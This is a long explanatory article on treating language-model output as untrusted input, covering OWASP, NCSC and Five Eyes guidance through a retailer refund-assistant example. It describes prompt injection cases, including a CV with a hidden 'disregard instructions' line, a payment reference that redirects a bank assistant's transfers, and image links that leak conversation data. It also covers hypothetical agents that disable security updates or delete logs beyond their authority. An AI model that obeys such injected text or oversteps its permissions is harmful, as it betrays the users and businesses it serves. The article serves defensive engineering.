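# Treating language-model output as untrusted input in business systems: the security guidance and the evidence for it

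## How a language model is connected to a business system

Software that receives text from a language model should handle it like text typed by a stranger, checking it before use and limiting the actions it can trigger. Security specialists call this treating model output as untrusted input. The rule matters wherever a company has connected a model to a web page, a database, a mailbox or a payment system.

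A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. It cannot open a database or send an email on its own. A company that wants a model to answer its customers writes an application around it, with ordinary code that assembles the model's input and decides what to do with its output. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the list of language-model risks published by the nonprofit software-security foundation OWASP, advises the people who write that code to "Treat the model as any other user". OWASP's reason is that anyone who can influence a model's input can influence its output. Connecting that output to other systems therefore gives that person indirect access to them.

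An online retailer might build a support assistant that reads the emails customers send, looks up their orders in a database, writes replies that appear in a web portal, and can request refunds.

### From prompt to action

The application assembles the prompt, which is the text it sends to the model, from several sources. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, usually come first. The retailer's system prompt might tell the model to be polite, keep to questions about orders and follow the returns policy. The customer's email and any earlier messages in the same exchange come next.

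A model's training does not cover the retailer's current returns policy, so the application finds the relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* describes the common design. Software cuts the company's documents into chunks in advance, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. When a question comes in, the application converts it the same way, fetches the chunks that match best and adds them to the prompt. A sample template from Cisco opens with an instruction to answer only from the documents supplied. Below that, the application inserts the documents under the heading CONTEXT and whatever the user typed under the heading QUESTION.

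The finished prompt joins all these parts into a single text. The headings help the model tell a document from a question, but they are ordinary text, and a document can contain the same headings. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, traces many of the security flaws in such applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

The model's output is also text. The application may display it, as the retailer's portal does with a reply. It may also act on the text or store it, for instance in a customer's file, where another program will read it or a later prompt will include it.

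To act on text, code needs a form it can read dependably, and the usual form is the tool call: structured output by which the model asks the surrounding software to perform an action. Along with the prompt, the application sends a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the details it needs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, offers account look-ups and refunds for lost orders as examples of what a tool might do. For the retailer, a refund request could look like this:

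```
{"name": "request_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "48213", "amount": 39.90}}
```

A tool call does not carry out an action by itself. In the flow that OpenAI describes, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs its own code with the details from the call, and sends back the result. The model then returns either a final answer or further calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code can therefore refuse a request before acting on it, and much of the security guidance concerns this step. A business does not always get the chance to refuse, though. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the business's application sees any record of it.

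A system becomes an agent when this exchange repeats and the model chooses the steps. NIST defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for example, by selecting and calling a function) and puts the result into the next prompt. The developer supplies a goal and some tools, and the order of operations depends on what the model produces at each turn, whereas in a conventional program the developer fixes that order beforehand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, counts memory and planning among an agent's usual parts. It also notes that such systems pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified.

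The retailer's assistant is a simple agent. The model determines whether an email calls for an order look-up, a refund request, both or neither. The assistant works in a loop, where the result of each step becomes input to the next. This matters for security because text in an order record can influence the tool call that follows.

### Two older flaws

Programmers had rules for handling untrusted input long before they had language models. Untrusted input is data that a program must check before use because someone hostile or careless may have shaped it. A trust boundary is the place in a system where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one and the program has to check it. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through the program, with validation code that lets data cross safely. Trust boundaries commonly run between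 the public internet and a private network, or between separate processes on one machine, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. Ignoring them leads to well-known security flaws.

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the retailer's website lets a visitor type a name and then lists the matching orders. A careless developer might build the query by gluing the name into a line of SQL:

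```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
run(query)
```

For a visitor who types Jones, the database finds the orders of Jones. But the database reads a quotation mark as the end of the name, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL has added a clause to the retailer's query. If the added clause makes the condition true for every row, the page lists everyone's orders. This is SQL injection. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends a parameterised query instead:

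```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
run(query, name)
```

Here the developer fixes the command first and passes the name separately. The database treats whatever replaces the question mark as a name. If that text contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds no match.

David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is rare in websites today. OWASP's cheat sheet calls it very common, but both sources recommend the same remedy.

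A parameterised query keeps data from turning into commands, but it does not check whether the person asking is entitled to the answer, a limit that also matters for language models. OWASP points out that an attacker can do without injection and replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to read but the attacker is not. For example, the attacker could submit someone else's order number. The cheat sheet therefore also advises least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs.

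Cross-site scripting is similar to SQL injection, but the injected code runs in a browser rather than a database. For example, a visitor to an online shop might post a product review containing a short program in JavaScript, the language that browsers run. The shop stores the review and later places it, unchanged, in the page it sends to other visitors. Their browsers run the script because they can't distinguish it from the shop's own, which came in the same page from the same site. The script can then copy the cookies that keep a customer logged in, or send requests in the customer's name. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the catalogue's entry for this weakness, calls this the stored kind. In the reflected kind, the script is in a link, and the site includes it in the page it returns to the person who clicked. A stored script can run long after it was submitted. In one of MITRE's examples, a script in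 a log message runs when an administrator, who has more rights than any customer, opens the log.

The main defense is output encoding. Before placing text in a page, the application replaces the characters that browsers interpret as markup with codes that browsers display as ordinary characters. MITRE illustrates the advantage over filtering with "<3", which people type as a heart. Because "<" can also start an HTML tag, a filter may delete it and leave only the "3". Encoding displays the whole heart and stops the browser from treating "<" as markup.

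In both flaws, stored text causes harm only when it reaches a sink, a place where another component interprets it or acts on it. The sinks that OWASP lists for model output include the browser, the database, the system shell (which runs typed commands), file paths and email templates. OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for passing model output to any of these without the checks that the receiving component needs. Each sink needs its own checks, since encoding that makes text safe for a web page does not protect a shell.

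### Prompt injection

When a language model sits between an attacker and the sink, the attacker can get the model to produce dangerous text rather than delivering it to the sink directly. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's.

An injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if it is in content that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. NIST explains that an indirect attack requires control only over a resource that the system will take in, so the attacker never has to interact with the application. The victim is often the application's legitimate user.

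David C gives the example of a recruitment system that adds each job applicant's CV to a prompt instructing a model to score it against the requirements. One applicant has added hidden text to the file, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the applicant's data has worked as an instruction. The applicant has no account on the recruiter's system and only sent a CV. The resulting approval does not look suspicious, because it contains no script or stray quotation mark, and a program that encodes it for a web page will display it unchanged.

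NIST likens the flaw underlying prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection. The comparison is accurate about the cause, but David C objects to what it implies about the fix. Developers who know SQL injection tend to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, and prompt injection has none, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

### The support assistant, point by point

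A customer emails a retailer to say that a lamp arrived broken. The retailer's application takes the email from the mailbox and combines it with the retailer's instructions and the relevant pages of the returns policy to build a prompt. The model returns a tool call to look up the order, and the application queries the database and adds the record to the next prompt. The model then returns a refund request and a reply. The application passes the request to the payment system, shows the reply in the portal and saves the reply with the case.

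| Step | Outside text that enters | Where model output takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | Subject, body and attachments, from anyone who knows the address | Nowhere yet |
| Retrieving the returns policy | None, as long as only trusted staff can edit the pages | Nowhere yet |
| Looking up the order | Free text in the record, such as a delivery note | The database query |
| Requesting the refund | None, if the payment system returns only a status code | The payment system |
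| Showing the reply | None | The browser of any customer or employee who opens the portal |
| Saving the case | The customer's words, whenever a later prompt includes the case | The stored file, and through it later prompts |

The email is the most obvious route for an attack. Under the definition above, hostile text in it is an indirect injection because the application fetches the email as content for the model to read, though one could argue that a customer who writes to the assistant is its user. The order record is easier to overlook because it comes from the retailer's own database and so seems trustworthy, but its delivery note contains whatever somebody typed at checkout, perhaps months ago. Stored cross-site scripting also exploits misplaced trust in user-supplied text that an application has stored.

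Treating model output as untrusted requires a trust boundary between that output and the database, browser and payment system, in addition to the one at the mailbox. A developer who thinks only of strangers on the internet will miss this second boundary. The customer's email is part of the prompt and may have influenced anything the model produces, so a refund request from the model deserves no more trust than the email did. If the customer's text tricks the assistant into misusing its power to start refunds, which the customer lacks, the assistant has become what security engineers call a confused deputy.

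The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that sorts customers' tickets and retrieves account information. The company has added a scheduling component from another supplier without a thorough review and given it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission decisions instead of checking each request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack exploits broad access, stale permissions and weak separation between the agents, and involves no prompt injection.

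## What treating output as untrusted requires in practice

If the retailer's portal places the model's replies in a web page without encoding them, it has the flaw that OWASP calls improper output handling, even if no reply has yet contained a script. Because the flaw is in the application's code, a model that is harder to trick might produce dangerous replies less often, but the customer's browser would still run any script they contained.

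OWASP separates this flaw from over-reliance, which means trusting output that is wrong or inappropriate. If the assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30, the reply will mislead the customer even if the portal encodes it correctly.

OWASP treats excessive agency as a separate risk from improper output handling. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers systems in which unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output can cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The usual causes are tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and important actions that nobody confirms. A support assistant that only needs to request refunds but can cancel any order has excessive agency, even if the application checks the format of every output. The two risks overlap. An oversized refund could count as either, since a check on the output or a tighter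 limit on the tool would stop it.

### How OWASP's advice has changed

The entry dates from OWASP's first list, in 2023. *LLM02* called the flaw Insecure Output Handling and defined it in almost the same words as the 2025 edition. It named the shell and the browser as examples of dangerous sinks and gave three pieces of advice. The 2025 edition added database queries, file paths and email templates, and expanded the advice to seven points.

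In its 2023 entry on prompt injection, OWASP gave the instruction "Treat the LLM as an untrusted user" (OWASP, 2023). For the retailer, this means that a refund request from the model should pass at least the checks that the retailer applies to a refund form on its website. The comparison with a user is limited, because a customer who fills in the form has logged in and is making their own request, while a model's output can reflect text from several people at once. The retailer therefore cannot tell from the output alone whose request it is.

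OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026, in which improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth and last, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a security-testing company, OWASP for the first time checked its members' votes against 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter.

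Invicti reports that the entry on output handling, though ranked lower, now also covers terminals, programming editors and applications that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a company that sells tests for AI agents, adds insecure code written by coding assistants to that list. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, attributes the lower rank to the other risks: "everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". The ranking cannot confirm his explanation, because it gives only the order of the risks.

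Such incidents are also hard to count. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses includes the problem as *CWE-1426*, but MITRE discourages using that entry to label real flaws. A script that reaches a browser through a model may therefore appear in public records as ordinary cross-site scripting.

The new edition also changed the numbering. LLM05 now refers to data and model poisoning, so a company that cites the code in a contract or supplier questionnaire needs to give the edition's year.

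### Web pages, links and images

A sink needs two kinds of check. A form check tests whether the output has the right shape for the sink and keeps the sink from executing it as code. Encoding, schemas (formal descriptions of the fields that data must contain) and allow-lists (lists of permitted values, with everything else refused) are form checks. An authority check tests whether this person may have this action carried out now. OWASP's entry on output handling deals mostly with form, and much of the advice on authority is in its entry on excessive agency.

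On the retailer's portal, the main danger is a reply that contains a script. Output encoding prevents the script from running, but the correct encoding depends on where the text goes, so OWASP asks for "context-aware" encoding. Encoding that makes a reply safe in the body of a page does not make it safe inside a script, where other characters have special meanings, or in a link's address, because browsers can run some addresses as code.

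Models often write in Markdown, a shorthand in which asterisks mark bold text and brackets mark links. The portal has to convert the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and many converters copy any HTML in the text straight into the page. The developer should turn that feature off or pass the result through a sanitiser, which removes all tags except a short list of harmless ones.

OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy. This is a set of rules, sent with the page, that limits where the browser may load scripts, images and other material from. If the encoding fails to neutralize a script, a strict policy can still stop the browser from running it.

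In one of OWASP's scenarios, a web application displays a model's output unsanitised. An attacker's prompt leads the model to return a script, which then runs in a victim's browser. OWASP blames insufficient validation of prompts, which is odd because the entry is about output. Encoding the output works whatever the prompt was, which matters because nobody can list every prompt that might lead a model to write a script.

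An image in a model's output can leak data without any script. A browser that displays a page requests each image from the address the page gives, and that address can have extra text attached. In 2023, OWASP described how an attacker might exploit this. A user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and includes in its answer an image whose address contains a summary of the user's conversation. When the browser requests the image, it sends that summary to the attacker's server, without the user clicking anything. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if somebody follows it.

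Encoding does not help if the portal is supposed to show images, because the portal will still convert the image's address into a working image. The portal needs an allow-list of sites instead, which a content security policy can make the browser enforce for images. The policy will not generally stop a customer from following a link, so the portal should restrict links to the retailer's own site or show the full destination. An allow-list can also fail if a listed site forwards requests elsewhere. The simplest solution is for the retailer to show no images from replies and have its own code add product pictures and tracking links from the order record. Widely used products have lacked these protections.

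### Databases, shells and files

When the assistant looks up an order, the model should supply only a value, such as the order number, and the developer's code should pass it to the database as a parameter. Some businesses let the model write the entire query so that employees can question a database in plain English. Parameters cannot protect this design, because the model's output is the whole command. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such a system to delete all the tables, and the application runs the resulting SQL without checking it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure Output Handling* advises against executing model-written SQL directly and recommends parameterised queries and strict query builders, which assemble a query from approved parts.

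Limiting the database account's permissions is another safeguard. In OWASP's example, an assistant that recommends products only needs to read the products table, and the developer should set that limit in the database itself. A request to delete the table will then fail, whatever led the model to write it.

A read-only account does not stop the assistant from reading a stranger's order, so the look-up also needs an authority check. The developer can build one into the query by requiring the order to belong to the customer who has logged in:

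```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?"
run(query, order_id_from_model, customer_id_from_login)
```

The model cannot influence the second value. Emails are harder, because they involve no login and a sender's address is easy to forge. The retailer may have to ask the customer to sign in to the portal before the assistant looks anything up.

An application that passes model output to a shell, or to functions such as exec and eval that run text as code, lets anyone who can influence the output run programs on the company's server. The Isle of Man advises never doing this automatically. Many tasks do not need a shell. In OWASP's example, an application has to save text to a file. A tool that only writes files is enough for this, while a tool that runs shell commands could also delete the files or send them elsewhere.

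Analysing a spreadsheet may require the application to run code that the model has written. That code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no passwords, has no connection to the internet or the company's internal systems, and limits how long a program can run. The sandbox protects what is outside it, but the code can still damage any files the company has placed inside it or produce a wrong answer.

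Model-generated code that a company adds to its own products will eventually run outside the sandbox. OWASP advises developers to review such code thoroughly and verify every software package it uses, because a model may invent a package name and an attacker may have published malware under that name.

Model output can be dangerous even when an engineer only views it in a terminal, the window for typing commands. Terminals treat certain character sequences as instructions to change the text's colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. MITRE warns that attackers can use these sequences to create fake prompts and, in some terminals, to execute code. An engineer who opens the assistant's log might then type a password into a fake prompt. The program that displays the log should remove the sequences or show them as ordinary characters.

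File names need a check as well. An assistant might choose the file name for a customer's photograph. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so a name that contains them can make the application save the photograph outside the intended folder and overwrite another file. This flaw is called path traversal. The application can avoid it by generating the name itself. Otherwise, it should work out the full path and confirm that it is inside the right folder before saving.

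### Emails and tool calls

Customers already trust email from the retailer's own address, which makes it useful to an attacker. If the application puts model output into an email template without encoding it, the output can add links and other markup to the message. In OWASP's scenario, a marketing email contains a script that runs in vulnerable email programs. Most email programs refuse to run scripts, so a false link is probably the greater danger. The application should encode the output, take the recipient's address from the customer's record and remove line breaks from the subject, because an attacker can use them to add hidden recipients. These measures would not catch a plain sentence asking the customer to ring a number and read out a card number, because it contains no code.

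An application usually checks the form of each tool call against a schema and rejects any call with a missing field, an unknown field or text where a number should be. It should also have an allow-list of tools for each kind of conversation. OWASP describes a chatbot that passes its output unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. An allow-list without those functions would have prevented the shutdown.

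Some tools need further limits on their arguments. For example, a tool that fetches web pages runs on the retailer's server, which can often reach internal systems. If the model may supply any address, an attacker can use the tool to read the company's internal pages. This attack is called server-side request forgery, and OWASP lists it as a consequence of improper output handling. The tool should accept only addresses on sites that the assistant needs.

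### Output that returns to a model

A retailer might use one model to sort incoming emails and another to handle refunds, and include the first model's summary in the second model's prompt. No encoding can make that summary safe, because the second model still reads the encoded text and may follow an instruction in it. OWASP lists a compromised "peer agent" as a trigger of excessive agency.

The application can narrow what passes between the two models. If the sorting model has to choose one of five labels, such as "damaged item" or "late delivery", the application can reject anything else, and the most an attacker can do is cause a wrong label. But if the refund model needs the customer's account of what happened, some free text has to go through. In its 2023 list, OWASP advised developers to mark such text clearly as untrusted, which may reduce its influence on the model but does not remove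 it. Developers should therefore design the authority checks on refunds on the assumption that the customer's email may have shaped the refund model's request, even though that model never received the email.

Some assistants save notes about a customer and add them to later prompts. Invicti points out that an injection into this memory, or into the documents from which an application retrieves passages, persists after the session ends and can affect every later conversation that uses the stored text. An attacker could send an email in March that affects conversations in June, after the retailer has deleted the email.

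Here too the application can store values, such as a preferred language or a delivery option chosen from a list, instead of prose. For notes that have to be prose, it should record where each one came from, keep one customer's notes out of another's prompts and delete old notes after a set time. The record of origins lets the retailer find and remove every note that came from a hostile email.

### A refund of £400 on a £40 order

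Suppose a customer paid £40 for a lamp that arrived broken. The retailer's developer has given the refund tool three fields: the order number, the amount and the account to pay. After reading the customer's email, the model returns this tool call:

```
{"name": "request_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "51877",
               "amount": 400.00,
               "pay_to": "original card"}}
```

The call has the five-digit order number, positive amount and payee that the schema requires, and it contains no script or SQL. It therefore passes the form check, whether the error came from an injection in the email or from a misplaced decimal point.

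The application needs a business rule that checks the order record and refuses any refund larger than the amount paid minus earlier refunds. For the lamp, the limit is £40 − £0 = £40, so the application refuses the £400 request. A maximum amount in the schema cannot replace this rule, because the same maximum applies to every order. If the retailer also sells a £900 sofa, the maximum must be at least £900, which would allow the £400 refund for the lamp.

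Now suppose that the model requests a £40 refund, but to an account that the attacker named in the email. The schema accepts the call as before. The amount equals the limit, so the business rule accepts it too, and the retailer sends £40 to that account. The developer could add a check on the payee, but removing the payee field from the tool is safer. The payment system can then refund the card used for the order, and the model's output cannot change where the money goes.

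The revised tool accepts an order number and an amount from the model. The rest comes from the retailer's own records:

```
def refund(order_id, amount, customer_id_from_login):
    order = look_up(order_id)
    if order.customer_id != customer_id_from_login:
        return "refused"
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        return "refused"
    return pay(order.original_card, amount)
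```

The first test stops one customer from starting a refund on another's order. The second also prevents repeated refunds, because a £40 refund on a £40 order reduces the limit to £0. The payment system has to check the limit and record the refund in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass before either is recorded.

These tests follow OWASP's advice to put authorisation in the systems that carry out an action instead of letting a model decide what is allowed. OWASP also calls for complete mediation, which means checking every request against the rules, even if the system has already approved a similar one. For example, a customer who was entitled to a refund yesterday may have received it this morning, so a new request needs a new check. When an assistant acts for a particular user, OWASP recommends that it use only the user's permissions that the task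 requires, instead of a shared account with full access. Respan describes similar advice in the 2026 edition, under which ordinary trusted code holds the credentials and rechecks each privileged call just before carrying it out.

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. The refund function, for example, gives the same answer to the same request however the model arrived at that request. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that more controls of this sort will make agents secure. Maccherone argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. Maccherone would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes.

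The refund rule does not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, because it compares each requested payment with the order. Maccherone's objection has more force where no such rule is available. If the customer invents the damage, the model may request exactly £40, on the right order, to the right card. The request passes every test in the function, and the retailer still loses £40. Code cannot determine from an email whether a lamp is broken. The retailer could require a photograph or the return of the lamp, and it could limit the number of refunds per day. OWASP lists such limits, along with logging, among measures that reduce harm without preventing it.

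OWASP also recommends human approval for high-impact actions. The approver relies on the information on the screen, and OWASP warned in 2023 that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. The application should therefore build the approval request from the order record and the tool call, not from the model's summary. An employee would then see the order number, the £40 and the last digits of the card, next to the customer's unedited email about the lamp.

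## Guidance from the United Kingdom and its Five Eyes partners

Government cyber agencies mostly advise businesses to assume that an attacker may influence a model's output, and to decide in advance how much harm the application could then do. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began giving this advice in 2023. In 2026 it published guidance on agents with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. These documents set out what the agencies recommend, but evidence that the measures work has to come from other sources.

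### Being content with the worst case

In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (August 2023), David C compared language models to beta software, which developers release for trial before finishing it. A company might use a beta product but not let it make transactions for customers. David C recommended similar caution with models because nobody yet fully understood their capabilities or weaknesses.

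The post describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers questions about customers' accounts and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference, the short note that accompanies a payment. When the customer later asks the assistant whether they are spending more this month, the model reads the transactions, including the injection, and sends the customer's money to the attacker. The customer only asked a question, so the bank could not have foreseen the payment from their request.

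David C's main advice was to design the system and its data flows so that the organisation can accept the worst case of what the application is allowed to do. The worst case is an empty account if the bank's assistant can pay anyone, but only a false answer or a leak of the customer's spending if it can just read transactions. The bank can work this out from the assistant's permissions, without estimating how often the model would follow injected instructions. This is useful because such estimates were scarce in 2023 and a new model can make them obsolete.

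The same exercise shows how the refund function in the previous section limits the retailer's losses. Whatever the model outputs, one customer can get no more through that function than they have paid the retailer. The retailer could set a lower limit if it finds that too much.

David C also warned that a supplier may change the model behind its programming interface, which can break prompts that used to work. A company that relied on careful wording to restrict its assistant might suddenly lose that protection. David C suggested that testers might need methods closer to social engineering, the practice of tricking people, to find inputs that make a model ignore its instructions.

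### Planning for a deputy that stays confusable

By December 2025 the NCSC's advice had become more specific. David C now called the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known measure reliably stops it from mistaking data for instructions. David C's definition of prompt injection also includes developers' mistake of treating the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated their instructions from untrusted content. This part is close to OWASP's rule.

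The post first recommends making developers aware of this kind of flaw, which many experienced web developers do not know about. The people responsible for a company's risks also need to know that some risk will remain whatever they buy. David C advises them to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

The next recommendation is to build deterministic safeguards, which are checks in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. David C considers these more important than trying to keep hostile text away from the model. When a model can call tools, the designer should imagine that an attacker has direct access to those tools, because a successful injection may have the same effect.

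David C borrows a rule for setting permissions from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone can email the retailer, and a stranger has no right to look up orders or request refunds, so the assistant should have neither tool while it is reading an email from an unknown sender. It could still answer a general question about the returns policy and ask the sender to sign in. Once the customer signs in, the assistant could look up that customer's orders and request refunds on them, since the customer is allowed to do both on the website.

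The rule is harder to follow when a prompt contains text from several people. Suppose the retailer adds the manufacturer's description of the lamp. The manufacturer isn't allowed to see customers' orders, so under a strict reading the retailer would have to remove the look-up tool again, even though the customer has signed in. The retailer could have an employee check the description before the assistant uses it, or leave it out of any prompt that comes with tools. Checking takes time, and leaving the description out makes the assistant less helpful.

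Limiting a model's permissions does not prevent every attack either. In David C's recruitment example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The applicant has no privileges on the recruiter's system, so the model that reads the CV should have no tools. But it still has to return a score, which is what the applicant wants to change. If the recruiter invites every candidate above a certain score, the applicant can influence the invitation even though the model has no tools.

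In such cases, according to David C, a language model may be the wrong choice if the system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after the safeguards. The recruiter might accept that a few weak candidates will reach an interview, where a person will meet them. A hospital that used the same design to control entry to its medicine store should not accept that a few unauthorised people will get in. David C sets no threshold for tolerable risk and leaves that judgement to the organisation.

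The post gives a smaller role to measures that make an attack harder. Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data, such as by putting outside content between tags, and David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking made injection less likely to succeed. David C is more sceptical of filters that look for known phrases. An attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter that blocks one wording will miss others.

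The last recommendation is monitoring. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work, and failed calls can reveal the early ones. If the retailer records each request that the refund function refuses, and someone reviews the record, repeated refusals from one account may expose an attack before the retailer pays out any money.

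David C wrote that companies might face a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases if they add models to most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. He based this forecast on analogy and did not estimate the number or cost of attacks in the post.

### What counts as a low-risk task

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, announced the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. ASD (2026) summed up its advice as deploying agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with partners including two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National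 Security Agency (NSA).

The agencies write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out many of the agents businesses are now building. But the agencies also tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access and autonomy as they gain confidence, and they describe controls for "high stakes" actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. The limit therefore seems best read as a starting point for organisations whose safeguards are still unproven.

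The document asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it does not define a low-risk task. By those criteria, looking up an order's delivery date carries little risk if the customer has signed in. A single £40 refund also has little impact, but the retailer may be unable to get the money back, and a thousand such refunds would cost £40,000. Whether the refund tool counts as low-risk therefore depends on limits outside the model, such as a daily cap.

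The agencies also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent. A business might simplify or eliminate a repetitive process. The retailer could let customers request refunds through a form with a drop-down list of reasons. This would remove the model from the decision, and so remove the prompt injection risk.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They illustrate privilege risks with an agent that manages purchasing for an organisation. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access,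 and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The attacker does this by sending carefully written requests, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Every action appears under the name of a trusted agent, so the records look legitimate, which delays discovery. Because a log that identifies only the agent is of limited use, the retailer's log should also record which customer's case led to each refund request and which texts were in the prompt.

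Several measures could have interrupted the attack. The payment system could have checked each request against a purchase order, as the refund function checks the customer's order. The organisation could have withdrawn the agent's access to contracts it did not need. It could also have stopped the other agents from acting on the purchasing agent's output without checking it. The rule about untrusted output addresses this last mistake most directly.

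Design and configuration risks come from poor choices during set-up, such as checking permissions once at the start instead of at every request. The agencies' example is the hypothetical support agent described earlier, which worked alongside others that handled billing and refunds.

To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete logs. The request works without hidden text or tricks because the system checks the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. An agent can also cause harm that nobody intends. In another example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as long as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts.

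Structural risks arise from the connections between agents. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false statements, which others treat as correct. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The original flaw involves no attacker, but the error spreads because the agents trust one another's output, and that trust later gives an attacker a way in.

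Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If three agents share the work of approving a payment, investigators may be unable to tell which one made the mistake. Full logs help, but the agencies acknowledge that useful entries are hard to find because agents generate so much repetitive text.

### Validation in the joint guidance

The passage headed "Validate outputs" in the joint guidance deals mainly with accuracy. The agencies recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources and having redundant agents check each other's work. They also recommend validating what tools send back to an agent, to keep harmful instructions out. The passage does not mention encoding a reply for a web page or passing a value to a database as a parameter, so a retailer could follow all of it and still have a portal that runs a script from a model's reply.

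Elsewhere the agencies advise placing security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and they refer readers to OWASP's lists for threat modelling. A developer who followed those references would find the advice on encoding. But the joint document never explicitly tells developers to treat a model's output as untrusted. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which is outside the Five Eyes, explicitly advises companies to train staff to treat an AI assistant's output as untrusted, especially when the assistant suggests sharing data, running commands or sending messages.

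The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Cross-checking between agents is likely to work better against random mistakes than against an attack. If one agent misreads an order number, another that reads the order independently may notice. But if both read the same hostile email, it may mislead both, particularly if they run on the same model.

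The document gives stronger guidance on what agents are allowed to do than on the form of their output. The agencies want a central service to verify identity and permission for every request while the system is running. They recommend giving an agent credentials only when it needs them for a privileged action. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs. Designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval, because an agent could classify a dangerous action as routine. The agencies list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of important records as actions that may need approval.

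Other recommendations depend on the model behaving as intended. The agencies suggest arranging the prompt so that some instructions take priority over others, writing explicit rules about what the agent must not do, and filtering inputs for injections, though they present input controls as a partial remedy. The document lists these measures beside hard limits in code without ranking them, whereas David C's NCSC post of December 2025 put deterministic safeguards first. That post would give a business with a small budget a clearer order of work.

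The agencies write that existing evaluations can react to small changes in wording and capture only part of real working conditions, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This supports their advice to favour reversibility and containment over efficiency, since a company that cannot show its agent is safe can still limit the damage the agent might do. It also means the agencies could not have based their long list of practices on reliable tests of complete systems.

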